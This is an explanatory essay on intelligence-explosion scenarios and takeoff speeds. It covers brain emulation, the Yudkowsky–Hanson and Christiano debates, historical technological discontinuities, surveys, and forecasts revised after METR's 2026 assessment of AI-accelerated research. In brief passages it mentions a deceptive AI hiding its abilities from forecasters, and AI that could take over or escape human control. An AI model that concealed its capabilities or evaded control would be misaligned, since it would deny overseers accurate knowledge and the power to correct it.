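Simple models can still do surprisingly well. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of the whole fly brain in which all neurons follow the same equations and differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons help to start feeding. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues gave a model the wiring of the fly's visual system and estimated the system's unknown properties by training the model to detect motion. The trained model's activity agreed with measurements from many earlier experiments. Researchers can evidently learn a great deal from wiring when a circuit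 has a well-defined job, but it is unclear how they would fill the gaps for circuits that perform tasks like writing a research proposal.

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems connected a whole-brain fly model like Shiu's to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. Supporters called it the first upload of an animal. Critics replied that the developers had chosen which neurons would trigger each action and that separate software worked out the detailed leg movements. The demonstration can't show that the model would produce a fly's behaviour without that help. The model also couldn't form memories as a living fly does.

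Computing power may be a smaller obstacle to brain emulation than missing biological knowledge. In 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate nearly ten million neurons, about as many as in a mouse's cortex. However, they built the model from general data about mice, so it did not copy any particular mouse's cortex. A human emulation would also need thousands of times as many neurons.

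### Hanson's multiplying copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines what would happen if emulation worked before researchers found another way to build human-level AI. An "em" is an emulated person who thinks and feels much as the original did. Companies would scan a few exceptionally productive people and make enormous numbers of copies. Hanson expects typical ems to run about a thousand times faster than human brains and guesses their economy would double every month or so.

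The trigger would be the ability to copy ems, even if they were no more intelligent than the people they came from. Today, a company that builds more machines eventually runs short of people to use them, and training a new expert takes decades. With ems, it could manufacture the workers too. The workforce would grow as fast as factories could produce computers to run it, and some of the workers would design better factories and computers.

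With λ at 0.9, as in the earlier example, a thousand copies of a research team would raise the pace of progress about 500-fold, because the copies would duplicate some of each other's work. One team running a thousand times faster would avoid that duplication, but a one-day experiment would feel to it like almost three years.

Emulation would pass the test of closure more convincingly than any other hybrid. Emulated scientists could do every kind of intellectual work the originals did, including deciding what to study, which is still difficult for AI systems. Tadepalli's worry that AI might learn too few research tasks would hardly apply. Copying a trained researcher would take little time, but producing new computers would still take months. As with AI, nobody knows whether r would be above 1. Ems could speed up their own minds by simplifying the simulation, but that would not make them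 more intelligent.

The weak point of the scenario is that it needs human brain emulation to come before an intelligence explosion. No emulation of even a worm is generally accepted as successful, while AI is already speeding up AI research at one company. AI software also does most of the neuron tracing, so faster AI progress would probably bring emulation closer. A human emulation might then result from an intelligence explosion already under way.

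Brain research could help trigger an intelligence explosion even if no one emulates a brain. Bostrom warned that partial success at emulation might teach engineers enough about the brain to build AI that borrows its methods. If they copied how the cortex learns but left out any particular person's memories and motives, the result would be a new kind of AI, and machines would lead any explosion that followed.

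## Whether the change would be sudden: the debate and the history of technology

An intelligence explosion could be very fast without being sudden. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, software progress is a hundred times as fast after three years, but it passes through every pace in between, so anyone measuring it each month would see it speed up. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, calls this a fast continuous takeoff. A discontinuity is a sudden jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. It doesn't have to start an explosion, because progress may return to its old pace afterwards.

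The usual terms make this difference hard to see. Researchers often call a continuous takeoff "slow", even when they expect it to last only a few years and to change the world earlier than a "fast" one would. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. People preparing for the most dangerous systems can first learn from weaker ones in a smooth takeoff, but not in a sharp one.

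### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether the change would be sudden on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting. He thought a single project might find a key insight into how to build a general mind. More hardware and the AI's improvements to itself would then put that project far ahead before its rivals could copy it.

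His main historical analogy was human evolution. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans about four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to farming, cities and spacecraft.

Hanson expected many firms to contribute small advances and to buy, copy and build on one another's work, so that no project could get far ahead of the rest. He compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and the world changed completely over several decades, but industrialization did not happen at any single moment. He also asked why Engelbart's group, which built tools for building better tools, had not got far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that the tools had left the engineers' brains unchanged, so most of the improvement process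 still ran at human speed.

The two men were partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky's analogy is about how much ability a small design change can add, while Hanson's is about how quickly an advantage spreads. If an insight greatly improved AI and every leading company had it within a month, the change would be sudden, as Yudkowsky expected, but no single project would control it.

### Hanson's growth eras

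Hanson did not expect the change to be slow. He used estimates of past population and output to divide human history into three eras of roughly steady exponential growth.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 280-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | 60-fold |

Another speed-up of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Each earlier transition took less than one doubling time of the era before it, which would now mean less than 15 years. Hanson therefore predicted extremely fast growth, but across a whole economy.

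However, three eras contain only two transitions, too few to establish how large such speed-ups usually are or when the next one is due. The evidence for one of them also depends on guesses about prehistoric populations.

Economic history may not divide into separate eras of growth. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* discusses a rival hypothesis, in which the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. Growth would then have been hyperbolic, accelerating smoothly for thousands of years before it stopped accelerating, and history would give no reason to expect a third transition. The figures for early periods are too rough to decide between the two accounts.

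### Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument for a smooth takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, he reasoned, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. It would be almost as useful, so somebody would pay for it. He argued that if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was worth raising half as much to train a weaker one that could still transform it.

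Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come first, and will already have sped up research by the time AI is great at it. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he claimed that when AI takes over the work from people, progress will at first continue at the pace people had already reached with AI's help.

Christiano proposed a test for distinguishing a slow takeoff from a fast one, based on world economic output, which now doubles about every 25 years. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Growth would therefore average about 19% a year over those four years before it reached 100%. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

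Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, checked whether past growth had ever broken this rule, with output doubling in some period without having doubled earlier in a period up to four times as long. He found two apparent exceptions. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. Growth probably also broke the rule between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution did not break it. Estimates for these early dates are sparse, so the exceptions may not be real, but they are a reason not to treat the rule as a law of economics.

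A takeoff that passes Christiano's test can still seem abrupt to people living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical economy in which AI can replace people completely and AI output triples every year. The table shows this case, with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
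| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output rises by 98% over the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would bring that to a full doubling. This takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though growth rose from 7% to 100% in three years.

If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Total output would have risen by about 12% over the previous four years, plus any growth in human output, so the takeoff would count as fast. Yet AI output would have followed a smooth exponential curve throughout. Christiano's test therefore measures speed, and failing it would not show that AI output had jumped. Frontier AI companies' combined revenue, which was growing eightfold a year in early 2026, is still a small part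 of world output. But if AI's output kept growing even half that fast until it rivalled people's, the takeoff would fail the test without any break in the trend.

### What the 2021 exchange left open

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then argued directly. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objects that 95% of the ideas behind an invention may not produce even 10% of its effects. He gives two examples. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas carried a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, added only a little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in playing strength.

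Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the exchange on chimpanzees. Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both went unused. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when it finally sets one up, but a company that cared about profit would have had one from the start. By the same reasoning, AI companies want useful systems, so they should find simple changes that bring large improvements early. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain opened up a huge range of abilities. Such additions therefore exist, and AI researchers might come across one.

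Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that mediocre self-improvement leads gradually to great self-improvement. He pointed out that a nuclear pile behaves very differently when each neutron leads to 1.001 new ones than when it leads to 0.999. This is true in the long run, but crossing the threshold of one is not enough for a sudden change, because at 1.001 the output grows by only 0.1% per generation and takes 693 generations to double. Doubling can take minutes in a nuclear pile, but it would take about 173 years if each generation of AI took three months to train.

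Recent evidence counts against Yudkowsky's guess that AI mediocre at self-improvement might precede AI that is great at it by only a month, or even an hour. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that by late 2026 AI had been contributing substantially to AI research for many months, while people still made the most important contributions. That looks like Christiano's intermediate stage. Yudkowsky could still answer that today's systems generalize less deeply than people do, and that nobody has yet built the kind that would set off an intelligence explosion.

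Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most deeply about whether a smooth trend would give any warning of a sudden change. Language models had become steadily better at predicting text, and some readers of the debate took this as evidence for Christiano. Others replied that nobody could have predicted which score would bring which new ability. Suppose an error measure falls by one point a year, and an AI is harmless at 80 but can take over the world at 79. A forecaster could predict when the measure would reach 79 without knowing what would happen then. Christiano offered to forecast things people care about directly, such as revenue or the jobs AI does. Yudkowsky doubted that these would give much warning, because regulation delays useful products and a deceptive AI might hide its abilities.

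Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, since both expected steady progress for the next few years. In November 2021, they were still arguing over EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, contradicted Christiano's view of modern AI.

Early in 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky considering an early win somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Google DeepMind's systems came within a point of a gold medal in 2024, and both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level in 2025. The early date slightly favours Yudkowsky, but the near miss a year before fits the smooth progress Christiano expected.

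### How often technologies have jumped

Both men chose examples that suited them, so a systematic search is more informative than another analogy. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It measured how many years ahead of the earlier trend each jump was. For example, if a machine's performance stood at 600 and had been rising by two units a year, it would take 100 years to reach 800 at that rate. A new design that reached 800 after five years would be a discontinuity of 95 years.

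The researchers counted a jump as large if it exceeded 100 years and as robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend. They found 63 events that caused jumps of at least ten years, but only ten of these events caused jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
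| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
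| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained a large and robust jump. The researchers had looked for technologies that people already suspected of jumping, and AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged that this probably skewed the collection heavily towards large discontinuities. The true share for ordinary technologies is therefore likely to be lower, although the records for some trends covered too short a period to show every jump. Even in this collection, such jumps occurred at an average rate of only about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly 1% per decade.

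The size of a jump also depends on the measure and the expected trend. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives but were not clearly cheaper for the same effect. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that ship sizes were growing along something closer to a hyperbolic curve, which made the ship only 11 to 13 years early. An AI system that looked like a sharp break from exponential progress might likewise fit an intelligence explosion already under way.

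Several of these jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners a few years later, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes kept getting faster and flying further. When their range reached the width of the Atlantic in 1919, the record speed for crossing it rose about fourfold, because all the earlier gains in speed entered the record at once.

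Anyone following the range of aeroplanes could have anticipated that jump. The same was true of the ballistic missile, which has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent. But physicists only came to understand that a nuclear bomb was possible shortly before governments began spending enormous sums on one.

Jumps were also more common in features such as size than in measures of how well a technology did its main job. This somewhat supports Christiano's claim that people make steadier progress on what they are directly trying to improve. But Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a warning of faster progress.

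Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a discontinuity equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. The playing strength of the best chess programs rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018, apart from one result four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though the comparison covers just two years of earlier results. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the low historical rate of discontinuities and then examines arguments that human-level AI might be an exception, including one based on human evolution.

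### An index and a single benchmark

The same method can show whether AI jumped in 2026. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 162.5 in June to 167 in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that 4.5-point gain would take about 0.32 years. It took about 0.24, so the new record came roughly a month early. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as it adds new results, which may account for up to a point of the gain. If the gain was only 3.5 points, the record came almost exactly on time.

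A ten-year discontinuity over the same period would have required a gain of about 143 points, but the record has risen by about 41 points since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. AI Impacts' threshold is therefore too high to be much use in a field that moves this quickly. A jump equal to two years of progress would not qualify, but it would give governments and companies two years less to prepare.

Scores on a single benchmark can rise much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September with the foundation's standard software.

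Part of the abruptness comes from the way percentages work. Scores barely rise while a benchmark's tasks are far too hard, then climb steeply as the tasks come within reach. The odds of success were about 1 to 200 in March. If they had tripled every month, the score would have been about 29% in late July and 64% in early September, very close to the real results. Three results can't prove that progress was steady, but steady progress could explain them.

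A leap on one benchmark has little effect on an index that combines many. Reducing Suffering's *AGI continues default trends* makes the same argument about an economy with 100 equally important parts. If one part suddenly became ten times as large, the whole would grow by only 9%. Averaging makes an index a better guide to the general pace of progress, but it could hide a leap in the one ability that matters most for improving AI.

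### Unreleased models

Outsiders see a company's progress only when it publishes results, so steady progress can look to them like a series of jumps. Suppose a company's best model improves by 14 points a year on the index, but the company releases nothing for 12 months. The public sees no change and then a gain of 14 points in one day. AI Impacts' method correctly gives a discontinuity of zero, because it compares the gain with the time since the last result. If the model had improved by 28 points in those 12 months, the release would be a year ahead of the trend, and outsiders would learn of the acceleration only after it had been under way for a year.

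METR's figure for Anthropic depended partly on three models that the company had not released, so the public record can lag behind in this way. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a company that made a sudden breakthrough could release weaker versions of the resulting model over several months, and progress would look gradual to the public.

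## Surveys and forecasts of an intelligence explosion

People who build AI systems might see an intelligence explosion coming before outsiders can detect it in published scores. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers about this prospect for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration METR later measured at Anthropic. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were at universities. The rest came from other businesses and nonprofits.

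Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming and then takes over more and more of AI research. They disagreed about what would happen next. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. The most common constraint, raised in 11 interviews, was computing power.

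These counts describe people who already took an interest in the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 14% accepted. They found the researchers through papers on self-improvement, conference workshops and personal contacts, though they also looked for people who disagreed with the others. Researchers who dismiss the idea are less likely to spend an hour discussing it.

### Company and university researchers

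Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research by gradually improving existing methods. University researchers were more divided, and several expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because even experts often can't recognize such ideas in advance. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, much of which he regarded as a huge search through possible ways to train a model.

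Each group had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. University researchers also face pressure, and one said that anyone who raises the subject there risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Believers also tend to leave universities for AI companies, so the two groups would differ even if working at a company changed nobody's mind. METR's findings now support the company researchers' expectation that AI would speed up AI research, but they don't settle the argument about explosive growth.

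Field and colleagues also asked what would show that an explosion was getting close. Programming ability came up most often, in eight interviews. A professor suggested an AI that could write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI. Others would watch for an AI that trains a fairly small language model by itself, a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, or an AI that can judge research ideas in a field it was not trained on. A forecasting researcher thought companies keeping their most advanced systems to themselves would be a sign of a fast takeoff. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to do this with models that could do AI research.

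A year later, it is hard to say whether AI has passed some of these milestones. One company researcher planned to watch for METR's time horizon to reach 40 hours, which he put at about five doublings away. At four months per doubling, that would take until about spring 2027. The horizon had already reached about 16 hours by May 2026, but METR does not think its current tasks can reliably measure longer horizons, so AI could pass 40 hours without anyone being able to confirm it. Anthropic's staff have reported a twelvefold gain in productivity, but only in informal polls.

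### Larger surveys

AI Impacts has asked much larger groups of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about the feedback loop. Respondents read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, better AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. In each of the surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, about half considered it at least as likely as not.

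That result hardly changed between the last two of these surveys, even though ChatGPT came out in between. Over the same period, respondents moved their date for machines that outperform people at every task 13 years earlier. They evidently changed their minds much more about when AI would arrive than about how it would affect the pace of research. The question also assumes that AI already does nearly all research, so someone who expects this to take a century can still think the argument is right.

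The wording of a survey question can change the forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Anyone who presents one date as what AI researchers believe has to explain the other.

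The response rate to AI Impacts' surveys of researchers fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, when 2,778 people took part. The answers also become outdated quickly. AI Impacts published another survey in September 2026, but respondents had completed it in December 2024, about ten months before progress at Anthropic sped up.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2026. It compared AI experts with superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would give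 only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century.

FRI's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could do all of AI research and still fail this test because it was a mediocre lawyer or teacher. However, an intelligence explosion would probably fill such gaps within a few years, so a forecaster whose median is 2050 can't have considered an explosion in the 2020s very likely. FRI has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

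### Forecasts that moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes detailed forecasts and revises them often. In December 2025, it released a new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point.

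The group then moved its dates earlier again. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo changed his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland made a similar change. They define this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), three of the *AI 2027* authors drifted towards FutureSearch's more cautious dates during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards earlier dates in early 2026.

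In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the group's dates only slightly closer. Its forecasters were somewhat more confident because they had improved their model and gathered more evidence. Three months later, METR's report led to a much larger change. Lifland moved his expected date for a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that can take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. All the group's forecasters thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

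Mowshowitz, who quotes these forecasts, thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. He also points out that a small change in the growth rate can change a forecast date a lot. If a milestone requires a thousandfold improvement, a system needs about ten doublings to reach it, which take 40 months at four months each or 20 months at two months each.

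In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed development, as Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. His timelines were much longer in a 2023 interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, where he gave a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Spread evenly over the years to 2030, 15% is about 2% a year. Christiano had argued for a smooth takeoff in a 2018 essay, and the new forecast is compatible with that view because a smooth takeoff can be very fast.

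Christiano was already worried before METR published its findings. In October, he told reporters that AI might become too powerful for people to control within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. One of his main reasons was progress in mathematics, where he thought AI had produced more advances in October than people had in the previous decade. In a November lecture covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that machine learning might see a similar surge because it resembles mathematics in some ways, though he acknowledged that it is messier and depends more on computing power. That difference is important because a computer can check a formal proof without training a new model.

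Christiano's numbers are personal judgments. In the published text of his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says that no quantitative model or set of similar past events can supply a probability for an AI takeover. The same is true of many other forecasts in this field. For example, a commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave early 2031 as his median for the full automation of AI research, then revised what he had written after more careful thought and admitted that his views were not very stable.

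### Reasons for expecting later dates

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, was more cautious than Kokotajlo and Lifland. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He thought progress might slow because AI can't learn continuously on the job, or because there is less training data from people at the top of a profession. He also expected computing power to become scarce in about 2028, which would matter more if better algorithms had depended on it all along. Recursive self-improvement was one of the biggest uncertainties in his forecast, because he thought it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or become extremely fast.

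Ege Erdil, whose estimate of r for computer chess was below 1, has publicly argued that transformative AI is still decades away. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, he and Lifland disagree mainly about whether better benchmark scores will lead to large real-world effects. Their short-term forecasts are therefore hard to use to decide who is right. When Epoch AI compared people's predictions for 2025 with the results, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

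Naam similarly distinguishes benchmarks from real work. He praises the AI Futures Project and METR for their often "stunningly accurate" predictions, but he thinks they lacked data on real tasks. OpenAI and Google have since published such data, and he argues that forecasters should give it more weight than trends in test scores.

In a September 2026 white paper, Chan and colleagues warn of an intelligence explosion but call it far from certain, as Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The obstacles they mention, such as shortages of computing and diminishing returns, also limit growth in the economic models.

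The table shows how much the milestones differ.

| Forecaster | When they answered | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
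| Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Median 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |

### Who expected the acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allows a rare check on forecasts of the feedback loop. Its central estimate was a twofold speed-up in AI R&D. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

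If Greenblatt meant the overall pace, his range covered only 15% to 30% of the extra speed METR found. If he meant AI's own contribution, which was about 1.7 times by METR's central figures, his range covered between a fifth and two-fifths of the extra speed from AI. He could still be right in that case, since AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times at the low end of METR's range.

Kokotajlo had expected the trends to slow down, if anything, and had given about a 4% chance to what happened instead. This does not prove his model wrong, because events that a good forecaster gives a 4% chance should occasionally happen. But if another model had seemed equally plausible beforehand and had assigned the same event a 40% chance, that model should now be considered ten times as likely as his.

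The AI Futures Project's largest mistake was about how much AI speeds up research, which is what METR measured. The group had postponed its dates in December 2025 partly because it expected smaller gains from AI before full automation. In November 2026 it calculated that, if METR is right, AI's acceleration of research is five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. Yet by Naam's measure, the length of real tasks that AI can complete reliably is far behind the scenario. *AI 2027* was apparently too cautious about how soon AI would speed up research and too optimistic about how well it would handle real work.

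Others had underestimated the trends that feed into such forecasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR researcher in early 2026, reported that month-old forecasts of programming ability already looked much too conservative. The best measured time horizon had been about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By May, the longest time horizon on METR's chart was about 16 hours.

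The February 2026 post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that this trend would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been spending a rapidly growing share of their computing on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, but that growth could not last. After raising the share from 5% to 50%, a tenfold increase, a company can at most double it. The argument is sound but limited. By October 2026, METR had found no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic, though one could still appear by the end of 2027.

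According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. He was not surprised himself, and thought that anyone who was should have paid more attention to what the companies were already saying. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had arranged METR's assessment in anticipation of further acceleration. McCandlish had access to the company's data, so his lack of surprise is poor evidence of what an outsider could have foreseen. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo each published a number beforehand, which is harder than being unsurprised afterwards.

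### Shared sources and missing questions

The close agreement among many forecasters in November 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on the same information and often discuss it with one another. The AI Futures Project based its original model on METR's time horizons. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the AI Futures model. Cotra, who works at METR, thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her essay on the acceleration at Anthropic. The AI Futures forecasters and Christiano then changed their minds largely because of METR's findings. If METR overestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, most of these forecasts are too early for the same reason.

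Surveys of larger groups avoid some of this problem, but they provide little evidence about what would start an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that AI did nearly all research. Field and colleagues asked how AI would speed up AI research, and FRI asked about the arrival of AGI. None of these questions had respondents compare AI with genetic enhancement, brain implants or brain emulation, so the answers can't show how many experts had considered and rejected those other routes.

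Asking for a date also assumes that an intelligence explosion will have a recognizable start. One company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed objected to the idea that somebody will one day try recursive self-improvement and get it working, because he thought it was already happening gradually. If he is right, forecasters could agree about every stage of the process and still give different years for its start.

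In a pilot study with FRI, METR (2025) gave eight experts and ten superforecasters several hypothetical results from tests of AI systems and asked how likely a rapid acceleration would be after each. The group was too small to represent experts in general, but the method can show which results forecasters would treat as a warning. Researchers could also use it to compare triggers, for example by asking how much more likely an explosion would become if AI designed its own successor, or if someone emulated a mouse's brain.

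## What earlier writers predicted, compared with what happened

The forecasters who changed their dates in November 2026 were revising predictions about an idea more than sixty years old. In 1993, Vinge wrote that recognition of what was coming had spread through the sixties, seventies and eighties. Readers can check that claim against older texts. A writer could expect an intelligence explosion without knowing what would start it, name the right trigger but misunderstand how the feedback would work, or get both right and miss the date by decades.

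Nobody has yet observed a full intelligence explosion, so the old predictions can only be compared with a possible beginning, in which AI has probably helped one company double its pace of progress.

### Machines that overtake people, 1863–1964

In June 1863, Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that people were creating their own successors. Machinery had advanced from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern* far faster than any animal had evolved. Butler thought human selection did for machines what natural selection does for living things, and that people would find themselves the inferior race "in the course of ages". He noticed that machines already helped make machines, but he expected people to remain in charge of this for a very long time. The process he described therefore resembles the chip loop, in which people do most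 of each round's work. The letter is partly a joke. Butler imagined steam engines courting and marrying, and ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

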